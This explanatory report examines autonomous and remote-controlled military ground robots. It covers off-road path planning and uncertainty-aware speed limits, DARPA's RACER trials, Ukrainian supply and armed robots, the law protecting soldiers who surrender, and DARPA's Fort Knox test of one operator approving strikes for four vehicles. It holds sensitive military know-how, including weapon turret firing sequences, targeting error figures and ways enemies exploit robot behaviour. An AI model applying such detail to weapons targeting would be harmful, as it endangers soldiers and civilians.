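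A planner searches the grid for the path with the lowest total penalty and repeats the search as the grid changes. In *RAMP* (2022), the planner on a small wheeled robot planned ten seconds ahead and recalculated the path 20 times a second.

A controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and must also keep the vehicle from rolling over. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) tested steering software for this on a full-size vehicle in a Michigan off-road park at 14 to 36 km/h, while a separate controller held the speed steady.

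Finally, a monitor slows or stops the vehicle if a sensor fails, the position becomes too uncertain or too much of the map is guessed. It should be a simple program that the driving software can't override. The vehicle in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) had a speed limiter that overrode the autonomous controls.

### Grass, ditches and people lying down

Software for a road car can rely on lanes, traffic rules and a surface made for wheels. Off-road, military vehicles face uneven surfaces, hundreds of obstacles and incomplete maps, with no road network or driving rules, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *New machine autonomy to enable military unmanned ground vehicles*.

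A ditch hidden by grass is especially hard to detect because the laser pulses bounce off the tops of the grass, so the map can show level ground where there is a drop. The opposite mistake is to treat tall grass as a wall, which may leave the vehicle with no way across a meadow. The sensing software in *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning* struggled with certain vegetation and with changes in the light. The researchers wanted to test their planner, so they took their examples from areas where the sensing worked well. Their results therefore show how the vehicle drives when its map of the ground is good.

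The Ukrainian company Tencore makes the AI Kit, a module that drives supply robots. In Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), Tencore explains that the kit assesses the size and nature of an obstacle, such as a fallen tree or a damaged vehicle, without identifying the exact object. That may be enough to decide whether the way is blocked, but the robot also has to avoid a wounded soldier it could physically drive over. A person lying down is only about 25 centimetres high, lower than some logs and rocks that a tracked vehicle can cross. The kit's thermal camera, which it uses at night and in bad weather, should help, though a person stands out much less on a summer afternoon when the ground is as warm as skin.

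An enemy can also exploit how the software behaves. If a robot stops when something blocks its path, an enemy can easily hold it within a gun's line of fire by dragging a tree across the route. The AI Kit looks for tracks left by other vehicles, which is sensible because the ground there has already carried something heavy, but those tracks also show the enemy where to lay a mine.

### Software that measures its own uncertainty

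DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares the programme's sensing software to a driver on a country road. The driver goes over hills without braking at the top of each one, because roads usually continue on the other side, but slows down for a badly parked car and a cluster of cones. The software likewise predicts what it can't see and becomes more cautious when the evidence is ambiguous. This prediction is less safe near a front line, where there may be a new crater on the far side of the hill.

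To plan around such doubts, the software needs a number for them. In simplified form:

cost used for planning = expected cost + κ × uncertainty

The factor κ (kappa) sets how cautious the vehicle is. *ProTrav* (2026) tested three values on a simulated wheeled robot. At 0 the planner ignores uncertainty, at 0.842 it allows for all but the worst 20 per cent of possibilities, and at 1.645 for all but the worst 5 per cent.

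Suppose a strip of gravel has an expected cost of 12 and an uncertainty of 1, while a patch of grass has an expected cost of 10 and an uncertainty of 5. With κ at 0, the vehicle crosses the grass. With κ at 0.842, the gravel has the lower cost, at 12.8 against 14.2, and with κ at 1.645 the gap widens to 13.6 against 18.2.

The simulated robot tilted less with *ProTrav*'s method than with a standard one, even when κ was 0. Some of the benefit therefore came from considering many possible shapes of the ground rather than from extra caution.

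A cautious vehicle can still be fast, because it can speed up over ground it has measured well. *TravSUITE* (2026) combined predictions for the gaps in the map with an allowance for risk. In tests on real hardware, a vehicle using both made up to 80 per cent fewer navigation errors and was 5 per cent faster.

These methods help only with uncertainty that the software can detect. A network that was never trained on ditches hidden by grass may classify one as level ground with high confidence, and a buried mine may not affect the estimate at all.

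A simpler safeguard is to limit the speed so that the vehicle can always stop within the ground it has measured well. *RAMP* produced this behaviour on a larger robot, whose planned speed dropped at the edge of unknown ground. If *d* is the distance to that edge, *b* the braking rate and *t* the software's reaction time, the highest safe speed is:

speed = √(*b*² × *t*² + 2 × *b* × *d*) − *b* × *t*

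With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, this gives:

| Well-measured ground ahead | Firm ground (braking at 4 m/s²) | Slippery ground (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 48 km/h | 35 km/h |
| 10 m | 29 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 5 m | 20 km/h | 15 km/h |

### RACER, 2021 to 2026

DARPA wanted a driving "stack", a collection of algorithms, data and trained networks that could run on any vehicle with suitable sensors. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the University of Washington each built one and tested it on the same type of vehicle, a Polaris off-road buggy with drive-by-wire controls and extra roll protection. Under the original rules, the teams received waypoints, boundaries and a coarse map but could not use maps from earlier runs.

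DARPA (2022) published the results of the first experiment, HSToday reported the third, and Telematics Wire described a later one in Texas.

| Experiment | Runs | Length of a run | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Fort Irwin, California, 2022 | More than 40 | About 3 km | Just under 32 km/h |
| Third, Fort Irwin | More than 55 | 6 to 18 km | About 40 km/h |
| Texas | More than 30 | 5 to 16 km | 48 km/h |

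The second experiment, also in California, added steeper hills and slippery surfaces, according to Army Technology. In Texas the vehicles did equally well at night, and the teams could not practise on the terrain before the official runs. In the third experiment the vehicles covered 246 miles (396 km) in 24.6 hours, averaging only 16 km/h, well below their top speeds.

DARPA's goal for the first phase was an average of 18 km/h, with a person intervening no more than once every 2 km. After the third experiment, Stuart Young, the programme manager, said that the teams had increased their speeds while reducing interaction with the vehicles, but he gave no figures. *RACER's finish line* describes the final vehicles as navigating complex terrain "without human intervention", but it also gives no count of interventions or distance.

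The missing number matters a great deal to anyone who wants to send a vehicle out alone. If interventions come at random, the chance of finishing a trip without one is:

e^(−length of trip ÷ average distance between interventions)

For a trip of 15 km, the results are:

| Average distance between interventions | Expected on the trip | Chance of needing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km, the first-phase goal | 7.5 | Less than 0.1% |
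| 10 km | 1.5 | 22% |
| 50 km | 0.3 | 74% |
| 150 km | 0.1 | 90% |

One 15 km run without an intervention shows only that the average distance between interventions is probably above 5 km, by the same rule of thumb that applied to the SWORDS test hours. To show that the average is above 150 km, the vehicles would have to drive 450 km without an intervention, which is further than they drove in the entire third experiment.

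ASDNews' *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes the 240 km in Texas as "unoccupied", meaning there was no safety driver in the seat.

DARPA then moved up to a 12-ton, 6-metre tracked vehicle, introduced in its *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024). The vehicle drove more than 30 miles (48 km) in Texas, but in a route-following mode that mainly tested its basic controls.

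In October 2025, Army engineers at Fort Hood in Texas fitted the heavy vehicle with a mine-clearing charge, a line of explosives that a rocket pulls across a minefield. Inside GNSS reports that the vehicle opened a lane "autonomously". DARPA's account does not identify who or what fired the rocket, so the demonstration is evidence only about autonomous driving.

The following month, soldiers playing the enemy in an exercise at Fort Irwin sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. Young said that robots could replace scouts who go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory, though the robots in the exercise may not have driven that far. A sergeant praised the system, but DARPA did not publish how often soldiers had to rescue it.

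The Army has also paid private companies for similar software. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports awards totalling about $15.5 million to Forterra, Scout AI and Overland AI, which grew out of the University of Washington's research. Each company was to fit its software to Infantry Squad Vehicles, light trucks that carry nine soldiers, for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. The project manager, Colonel Ken Bernier, wanted to assess how reliable the commercial software was. No results seem to be public, so the trial has not yet provided the intervention figures missing from RACER.

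### Ukraine's supply robots

Unlike RACER, Ukraine's Lava regiment, a National Guard unit that specialises in unmanned systems, mapped the route first. A separate system travelled along it with a lidar and built a 3D model of the terrain. The supply robot then drove using that model and its cameras, which picked out the road, its edges and any obstacles. The software chose the manoeuvres, and the operator could change the route or set a speed for each section.

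*Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that this left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, compares the operator's new role to a dispatcher's. These are the unit's own accounts, and no one has independently checked the figures.

The map can't show what has changed since the scan, so the cameras and software have to handle those changes. According to InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026), the robot drove around obstacles by itself, and the operator took control before it reached dense vegetation. Neither account mentions a bigger change, such as a fresh crater across the whole track.

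InternetUA reports that rough ground and barriers currently limit the software to an average of 20 to 30 per cent of typical routes, and Kopach does not claim that it can drive 93 per cent of every route. The lower figure could mean about a quarter of each route or about a quarter of all routes, but either way the October mission was much easier than usual.

Mapping also puts another machine at risk. On active parts of the front, ground robots usually last only three or four missions. If a scanning trip is as dangerous as a delivery, scanning before every delivery doubles the number of dangerous trips. The increase is only a tenth if each map stays usable for ten deliveries.

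Tencore's best-known mission lasted longer, at 17 hours. In late August 2026 the 429th Achilles Brigade sent out Tencore's TerMIT robots, which are tracked carriers, with the AI Kit on board. Tencore's account doesn't give the distance or how often anyone intervened, so the mission can't be compared with Lava's 93 per cent. When a robot can't continue, the software follows a preset rule, which Tencore has not described.

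The company calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Katola (2026) points out in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that in November the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the first and had not named a unit. 24 Канал's *Водій в зоні ризику більше не потрібен* (2026) instead calls Lava's mission the first, although that mission took place about two months later.

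Tencore's two statements about what its robots do when communications fail don't fit together well. In Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026), the chief executive, Maksym Vasylichenko, said that a robot with the kit can detect the loss of signal and positioning and carry on with preset instructions. Three weeks later the company said it was still working on robots that keep moving without an operator, communications or GPS, and that most of the missions customers had requested needed this. Perhaps the existing kit can handle a short outage and a later version will handle a long one.

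Vasylichenko also relayed a commander's estimate that the kit had helped save more than 30 per cent of "the assets". If this means that three in ten robots that would have been lost survived, a robot that used to last 3.5 missions would now last about five (3.5 ÷ 0.7). But the estimate was made public by the company that sells the kit, and commanders may use the kits on easier routes, which would also reduce losses. Tencore had delivered more than 20 kits by November and scheduled another 210. These orders suggest that the units found the kit useful, but they do not show how often it needed help.

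### Taking over the driving

In a driving takeover, a person takes control of steering and speed from the software. The switch can be simple. *NeoRacer* (2026) describes a 1:12-scale teaching car with a toggle on the instructor's radio that switches the car between hand controls and the driving software. A small controller, separate from the main computer, reads the toggle. If the radio link fails, this controller puts the throttle in neutral and straightens the wheels. That works in a classroom, but a heavy vehicle on a slope would also need to apply its brakes.

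A takeover can also be partial. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a self-driving race car whose remote operator can cut the throttle and apply the brakes without taking over the steering. The operator can also take full control with a joystick, which sometimes saves the team from towing the car. The team rarely used manual intervention in tests and did not consider it a replacement for a safety driver.

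An operator can brake after noticing only that something is wrong, but to steer, they must know where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and which way is safe. *When Context Dominates* (2026) explains that a driver taking over must regain awareness of the situation, interpret the system's request and get back to the controls. A driver who has been doing something else responds more slowly, as does someone watching a Patriot screen. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

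*Buzz Buzz* (2026) reviews research on takeover requests, the alerts that tell a driver to take control. In a 2016 experiment by Gold and colleagues, traffic around the car made takeovers slower and worse. A spoken task did not slow them and had only a minor effect on their quality. So a complicated scene seems to hinder takeovers more than distraction does, at least when the distraction is only talking. An operator near the front line may face both, and has to work out what is happening from delayed video without feeling the vehicle tilt or slide.

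Suppose that an operator who has been watching for drones needs 8 seconds to understand the scene, and that the link adds half a second. If the software detects a hazard 25 metres ahead, the operator can take over in time only if the vehicle is travelling slower than about 11 km/h (25 ÷ 8.5 = 2.9 metres per second). If it detects the hazard at 10 metres, the limit is 4 km/h, a slow walk. On firm ground, the software could stop the vehicle within 25 metres from 48 km/h, and within 10 metres from 29 km/h. Away from enemy fire, the software should therefore stop a fast vehicle before requesting the operator's help.

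Under fire, stopping may be the worst choice, so it is valuable to arrange the takeover before trouble starts. Lava's operator took control before the robot reached the vegetation. A crew with a 3D map can mark the difficult sections in advance and have the operator watching the video well before the robot gets there. *Buzz Buzz* also suggests reducing surprise by using vibrations to tell drivers about road conditions while they do something else. These vibrations have to feel different from a takeover request, or drivers will confuse the two.

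Even a well-prepared switch to manual control can go wrong if the vehicle is in a bend and the operator's wheel is straight. The vehicle will lurch when the operator takes over, so the control station should first match the wheel to the vehicle's steering. The display also has to show clearly whether the operator or the software is driving, since otherwise neither could be steering.

The link may fail just when the operator needs it. Dense trees make it harder for the vehicle to navigate by camera, and they also weaken radio signals and block the line of sight to satellites. The software and the link can therefore fail in the same place, so the operator can't take over and the vehicle falls back on its lost-link behaviour.

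Lava hopes that one operator will eventually supervise several vehicles. If each vehicle needs a person 7 per cent of the time, as on the October route, and the needs arise independently, at least two of four vehicles will need the operator at once 2.7 per cent of the time. But if the software can drive only a quarter of a typical route, then even with two vehicles, both will need the operator at once 56 per cent of the time.

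## Ukraine's armed ground robots: remote gunners, surrender and mistaken targets

In November 2026, Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions, more than four times as many as in January. Few of these robots carry guns. On those that do, software may find a target and keep the gun pointed at it, but a soldier several kilometres away normally decides whether to fire. The operator can still shoot the wrong person, and a soldier who is trying to surrender is especially easy to shoot by mistake.

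### Many robots, few guns

UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* cites a Defence Ministry total of 203,019 missions from January to November. The army's battlefield-management system, Delta, logs each mission, and specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology cluster, check the results.

These totals leave out combat. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reports that about 95 per cent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 per cent are combat. If every unit used its robots the same way, the army would have carried out about 670 combat tasks in November (31,769 × 2 ÷ 95). The true number is probably lower, because this brigade has its own company of armed robots. In September, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reported only "dozens" of assault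 missions up to then.

Ukraine ordered over 22,000 ground robots between January and July 2026, according to a Defense One report summarised in UNITED24 Media's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's target for the year was at least 50,000 (CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth*). Many of these will replace losses. One brigade told Tencore, maker of the AI Kit, that it was losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month.

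### The Droid TW 12.7 and its trigger

The best-known armed model is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot from the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Its motorised turret carries an M2 Browning, a heavy machine gun that fires 12.7 mm bullets. The Telegraph compared the robot's size to a lawnmower's, according to Nasha Niva's *Secret weapon. Ukrainian robot machine gunner held off Russia for six weeks*. The Ministry of Defence approved it at the end of 2024, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine’s Gun-Wielding Robot Holds Frontline Solo for Over a Month*.

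Ukrainska Pravda's *Robots taking the place of soldiers* explains how Ukrainian gun turrets work. Engineers leave the machine gun almost unchanged and add an electric trigger. On the more advanced turrets, a shot goes through roughly these steps:

1. The operator sets a sector, and the turret sweeps it by itself.
2. When the sensors pick up movement or heat, the software starts tracking the source and alerts the operator.
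3. The operator looks at the video, perhaps alongside pictures from a drone overhead, and decides whether this is an enemy.
4. The software corrects the aim for distance, wind, type of ammunition and the target's movement.
5. The operator fires.

DevDroid's lighter model, the TW-7.62, also detects and tracks targets automatically and has a computer that corrects the aim, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Droid TW 7.62 UGV Helps Repel Russian Assault*. Ukrainska Pravda reports that a human controls the firing to avoid friendly fire.

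Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the 3rd Assault Brigade's armed-robot company, NC13, described one function that may not fit this pattern. The operator of a grenade-launcher turret can mark the boundaries of a wood, and when infantry pass through it, the turret will "independently engage targets", firing across the wood in a zigzag. If the turret waits for movement and then opens fire, it is an autonomous weapon system. If the operator sees the infantry and orders the zigzag fire, the software only decides how to spread the grenades. Zinkevych then mentioned entering coordinates, which suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the operator orders the fire.

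Grenade launchers can also fire at targets outside the turret's line of sight, so their aim depends on compasses, gyroscopes and satellite positioning. A heading error of one degree moves the grenades 35 metres to the side at a range of 2 km. The operator could choose the right target and still hit friendly soldiers in the next tree line.

The robots typically travel at up to 15 km/h, on routes that now run 15 to 20 km through the area under drone attack, so the operator may need an unbroken link for hours. Units switch between radio, fibre-optic cable, relays on drones and Starlink. The Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield* also lists mesh networks, in which each radio passes on the others' signals. Bidochko reports that Starlink's uplink often can't carry continuous video from an armed robot, even without jamming. Poor video may be good enough for following a track but is much less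 useful for identifying who is in front of the gun.

Press reports often leave out the operator. The title of Litnarovych's *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* does so, though the article describes the TW-7.62 as remotely operated. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, claims that the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces" for 45 days. A label marks this summary as AI-generated. Researchers who use such entries to count autonomous attacks will include attacks by remote control. The wording also omits the person who chose the target, whom investigators would need to question first after a wrongful shooting.

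### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The robot in the OECD's entry was a Droid TW 12.7 that replaced an infantry team at a crossroads in the summer of 2025. Its operator was about 10 km away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Aerial drones monitored the area, and once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired.

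Over the 45 days, the operator sent the robot to its post each morning, and it withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. Charter 97 (2026), which summarises a Business Insider interview with Zinkevych, reports that a crew about 4 km from the front serviced it every two days. Each service took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries.

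Even without infantry at the crossroads, the defence needed an operator, drone pilots and a maintenance crew, who were all much further from the Russians than the soldiers they had replaced. The 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, claims that no Ukrainians died and that every Russian attempt to break through failed. It has not published the number of attacks, how many people the gun hit, or how often the operator decided not to shoot.

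Much of the robot's work was suppressive fire, shooting into an area to make the enemy take cover or turn back. This suits a remote gun because it doesn't require much accuracy, but the operator is less likely to identify each person in the area. In Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*, a company commander describes using another armed robot, the Liut, to fire all its ammunition along a tree line where Russian infantry were moving. A soldier in those trees who wanted to surrender would have found it hard to get anyone's attention.

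### The 28-robot assault

Attacking is harder than guarding a crossroads. In early November 2026 Voyenny Osvedomitel, a pro-war Russian Telegram channel, reported a Ukrainian assault with ground robots near Lyman, in Donetsk region (*Nove razsežnosti vojne*). Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists the 28 machines that Russian sources counted:

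| Robots | Armament |
|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT-4 anti-tank launchers each |
| 8 | Explosives, to detonate at Russian positions |
| 2 | One Mk-19 automatic grenade launcher each |

An AT-4 fires only once, so the first group had 36 shots between them. No Ukrainian infantry took part, according to 24 Канал.

The Russians reported stopping the robots with munitions dropped from the air and with FPV drones, small explosive drones that pilots steer using an onboard camera. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) agrees that the Russian drones won. There is video of the battle, but the number of robots and the explanation for their defeat come from the Russian side. 24 Канал calls jamming the main obstacle to larger attacks of this kind but does not claim that it decided this battle.

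Drones are a plausible explanation, because a robot moving at 15 km/h needs four minutes to cross a kilometre, long enough for several drones to find and attack it. The robot has nobody on board to clear a jammed gun, push it out of a crater or continue on foot if it is lost. Soldiers may also have to follow the robots to hold captured ground. After the Khartiia brigade's robot assault in late 2024, people had to enter the position to secure it and found Russian bodies, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*.

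Probably no Ukrainians died in the failed attack. Washington Technology puts the price of a ground robot at $10,000 to $30,000, so losing all 28 would have cost between $280,000 and $840,000. But the attack may have required dozens of soldiers, because each additional machine still generally needs another operator, according to Bidochko.

A lost link was also a danger with the eight explosive robots. One that stops in a field with its charge armed becomes a large mine that can kill a civilian months later. Disarming the charge when the link fails would reduce that danger, but the enemy could then prevent the explosion by jamming the link.

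### How to surrender to a robot

In January 2026 three Russian soldiers in white winter camouflage surrendered to a Droid TW-7.62 near Lyman. They walked towards it one by one, according to SOFX's *Ukrainian Ground Robot Captures Three Russian Soldiers in Unmanned Assault* (2026), which describes footage that DevDroid released. The Week's *Ukrainian robot Droid TW-7.62 capturing Russian soldiers in battle fields* (2026) adds that they had their arms raised and one of them was covered in blood. They took off their gear and lay down beside the robot. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the machine autonomous but also explains that it works under remote supervision.

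Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, forbids attacks on people who clearly express an intention to surrender, are already in the enemy's power, or are too badly wounded to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule applies if the attacker recognises that a person is out of the fight, or should recognise it in the circumstances. A blurred screen is therefore not a complete excuse, because a careful operator might still have noticed raised arms or waited for a better picture.

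If an operator shoots a surrendering soldier, others who see it have a reason to keep fighting. The operator therefore has to notice the surrender before firing.

How much the operator can see depends on the distance and the zoom. For a camera whose picture is 1,920 pixels wide:

pixels across an object = 1,920 × width of object ÷ (2 × distance × tan(half the angle of view))

The table applies this to a raised arm 10 cm wide, with invented but ordinary camera settings.

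| Distance | Wide view (60°): width of scene | Pixels across the arm | Zoomed view (10°): width of scene | Pixels across the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 115 m | 1.7 | 17 m | 11 |
| 300 m | 346 m | 0.6 | 52 m | 3.7 |
| 1,000 m | 1,155 m | 0.2 | 175 m | 1.1 |

In the wide view, the arm is almost invisible at 300 metres. Zooming in makes it visible again but hides everything outside a 52-metre strip, perhaps including a second soldier who is still aiming a rifle. A commander in the Khartiia unit told Ukrainska Pravda that combat robots were working 1 to 2 km from enemy positions. At that range even the zoomed camera would barely show the arm, and compressing the video for a weak link would blur it further. Some sights zoom in further, but their view is even narrower.

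An aerial drone can show the operator whether there are other soldiers behind a wall, but raised arms are hard to distinguish from shoulders when seen from directly above. A thermal camera shows a warm body at night but may not show a white cloth. The operator cannot hear a shout unless the robot carries a microphone.

Delay matters here too. A long burst would continue for about two seconds after a soldier raised their hands, and at a range of a kilometre each bullet takes more than a second to arrive. An operator can limit the shots fired after the surrender to five by firing five rounds at a time and watching for at least two seconds before the next burst.

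A person surrendering may not know there is a camera to signal to. Near Huliaipole, Russian soldiers surrendered after hearing a machine gun, without realising that a robot was firing it, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot*. Ukrainian soldiers close behind the robot took them prisoner. If the robot had been alone, the Russians might have raised their hands towards an imagined gunner while the camera pointed elsewhere.

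### From raised hands to custody

An armed robot can't search a prisoner for grenades or bandage a wound, so people eventually have to take over. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Units Forced Over 100 Russian Soldiers to Surrender This Winter* describes several cases in which drone operators kept surrendering soldiers in view and directed them towards Ukrainian lines until troops could take custody.

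The 3rd Assault Brigade used this method in July 2025, six months before the surrender near Lyman. Explosive drones and robots struck a Russian dugout, and when another robot approached, the survivors surrendered to avoid being blown up (Ukrainska Pravda, *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, 2025). One robot had broadcast "Surrender or die", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and a drone then led the prisoners to waiting soldiers.

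Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026) reports that a special unit of Ukraine's security service used a Droid TW 12.7 ground robot to carry away a captured Russian, then handed him to colleagues.

The journey is dangerous for the prisoner. If the drone guiding him loses its link, another Ukrainian operator may see only a Russian soldier walking towards Ukrainian lines. Operators therefore need to tell neighbouring units about a surrender as soon as it happens. If unusual conditions of combat prevent captors from bringing prisoners to the rear, Article 41 also requires them to release the prisoners and take all feasible precautions for their safety. It is unlawful to shoot a prisoner because nobody is nearby to collect him.

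Ukraine has a practical reason to take trouble over this, because each prisoner can be exchanged for a Ukrainian held in Russia.

### What a machine firing by itself would have to recognise

The turrets Zinkevych describes detect movement and heat. A man walking towards the gun with his hands up produces both, as an attacker does. At present this causes an unnecessary alert at worst, because a person then looks at the picture. If detection alone triggered the gun, it could have killed all three men who surrendered near Lyman.

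More advanced software could learn to recognise raised arms, but posture alone does not show whether someone is surrendering. The men near Lyman lay down in front of the robot, which is also how a soldier takes cover to shoot. A wounded man may be unable to raise his arms, and a man who raises one may be throwing a grenade. One soldier in a group may wave a white cloth while the rest keep firing. The law protects a person who intends to surrender as long as he commits no hostile act, so the software would have to interpret what each person was doing and keep checking for changes.

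It would also have to be right many times in a row. Suppose that it checks a surrendering soldier once a second and wrongly classifies him as a threat in one check out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one during a one-minute walk to the robot is:

1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 5.8%

The machine would shoot about six of every 100 soldiers who surrendered in this way. Requiring two wrong results in a row before firing would reduce the chance to about 0.006 per cent if the errors were independent, but the smoke or unusual posture that caused the first error would probably cause the second as well.

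Human operators also misread pictures, but they can hold fire when they are unsure. An autonomous gun could be programmed to hold fire in unclear cases too, but an attacker could exploit this by approaching with his hands half raised.

### The missing accident record

Little is public about accidents with ground robots in any country. Two of the better-known failures, the gun movements on SWORDS and the Uran-9's lost links, became public largely through remarks at conferences. In Ukraine, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade told Small Wars Journal (2025) that the unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and one to operator error.

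One error in 60 missions is compatible with a true rate between about one in 2,400 and one in 11, so it is weak evidence of how often operators make mistakes. The figure also includes only errors that destroyed a robot, so it would omit a case in which an operator fired at the wrong person and brought the robot home.

None of the accounts of the Droid's operations mentions a shot at a friendly soldier, a civilian or someone surrendering. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because most of the information comes from the units and the manufacturer. An army at war has good reason not to tell the enemy how its weapons fail, and a company that sells robots is unlikely to publish footage of them failing.

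Rewards may also discourage units from reporting mistakes. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian system called ePoints, which verifies completed missions and gives units points to exchange for equipment. This encourages units to document their successes, but a unit that admits to a mistaken shot may gain nothing and lose trust.

The Patriot shootdowns killed allied aircrew, and their governments investigated. When a remote gun kills a soldier in no man's land, the operator may be the only witness, and it may be impossible to establish later whether the soldier had his hands up. Video of the shooting could help. Delta already logs the missions, so Ukraine could attach footage of every burst and a note of any mistaken or narrowly avoided shot, and keep the file secret until after the war.

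### Soldiers saved, and time to hold fire

The evidence that robots save soldiers is strongest for unarmed robots. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back alive after a 64 km mission. A Ukrainian General Staff model from 2024 projected that systematic use of ground robots could cut losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent. Zelenskyy equated 22,000 missions with lives saved 22,000 times, which assumes that every mission would have killed someone if soldiers had done it on foot.

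Zinkevych summed up the advantage of armed robots as "robots don't bleed". The crossroads is a good example, because an infantry team would have spent six weeks under attack there.

Remote control could also protect enemy soldiers. An infantryman who sees a figure approaching in the dark may die if he waits to find out who it is, and a soldier who pretends to surrender may be hiding a grenade. An operator 10 km away risks only the robot by waiting, so commanders can order remote gunners to hold fire longer than infantry, until they are sure.

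Operators cannot always be that patient, because if the robot is the only defence at the crossroads, losing it opens the road. Ukrainska Pravda reports that automatic detection allows one operator to control three or four sectors at once, which leaves less time to study each figure. Operators can also use their advantage to attack by surprise. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators killed five Russian soldiers near Dobropillia with three aerial drones and two gun robots that the Russians never heard. The operators' extra time made no difference to these soldiers, but the surprise was not in itself unlawful, because the law does not generally require attackers to offer soldiers a chance to surrender first.

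Humanitarian lawyers worry most about removing the human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Olena Kryzhanivska, the defence analyst who first reported on the crossroads, told Washington Technology that many Ukrainians also oppose letting ground robots decide to kill, because children and elderly people still live in the areas where the army fights.

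Jamming will make that position harder to maintain. Russia has been jamming Starlink's satellite frequencies since mid-2026, and Robert Tollast of RUSI, a British defence research institute, told Noone that Ukraine would probably find a way to make its ground robots fully autonomous. If jamming stops the gun at a crossroads from firing, the commander can send infantry back there, try to get a still picture and an approval through the weak link, or let the turret fire at whatever moves. The last option keeps soldiers away from the front, but nobody would be watching for people raising their hands to surrender.

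## DARPA's Fort Knox experiment, 2026: one person approving fire for several vehicles

In Ukraine, each extra armed robot generally needs an extra operator. On 15 October 2026, at Fort Knox in Kentucky, DARPA instead had one operator supervise four unmanned vehicles as they searched a range for simulated enemies. The vehicles drove themselves, but the operator had to approve every attack. This approval protects people only if the operator has time to check each target properly, and each extra vehicle reduces that time.

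### Four vehicles on a hillside

DARPA wrote in a post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, that the vehicles "worked as a team" to search rolling country for enemy forces. According to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), one vehicle climbed a hill, guided by satellite images, while the other three waited. Halfway up, it detected a possible target and stopped. Two of the others moved up in support, and a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards (270 metres) away.

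The vehicles came from RACER, DARPA's off-road driving programme. Between them they carried sensors, weapons and "non-kinetic" equipment, which usually means things like jammers. Onboard software chose the paths and spotted the possible target. DARPA's description of teamwork suggests that the two supporting vehicles moved up by themselves, but the operator may have sent them.

The operator could review what the vehicles had found and decide whether to launch an explosive drone at it. Satellite images also helped to locate possible targets. The link had to carry at least a picture to the operator and a "yes" or "no" back. Unless the organisers added jamming, the Kentucky range had none of the jamming that broke links in Ukraine.

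US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, had asked for the demonstration to learn whether such vehicles could go ahead of its troops and find the enemy. Driving may be the easier half of that task. Stuart Young, who managed RACER, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that detecting and avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically need different sensors and algorithms. RACER's hundreds of kilometres across rough ground therefore don't show that software can distinguish tanks from civilian vehicles such as tractors.

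The threats and the strike were simulated, so a wrong approval could not have hurt anyone, and the operator presumably knew that. One successful demonstration can't show how often the software identifies the wrong target, or how often a person would notice the mistake.

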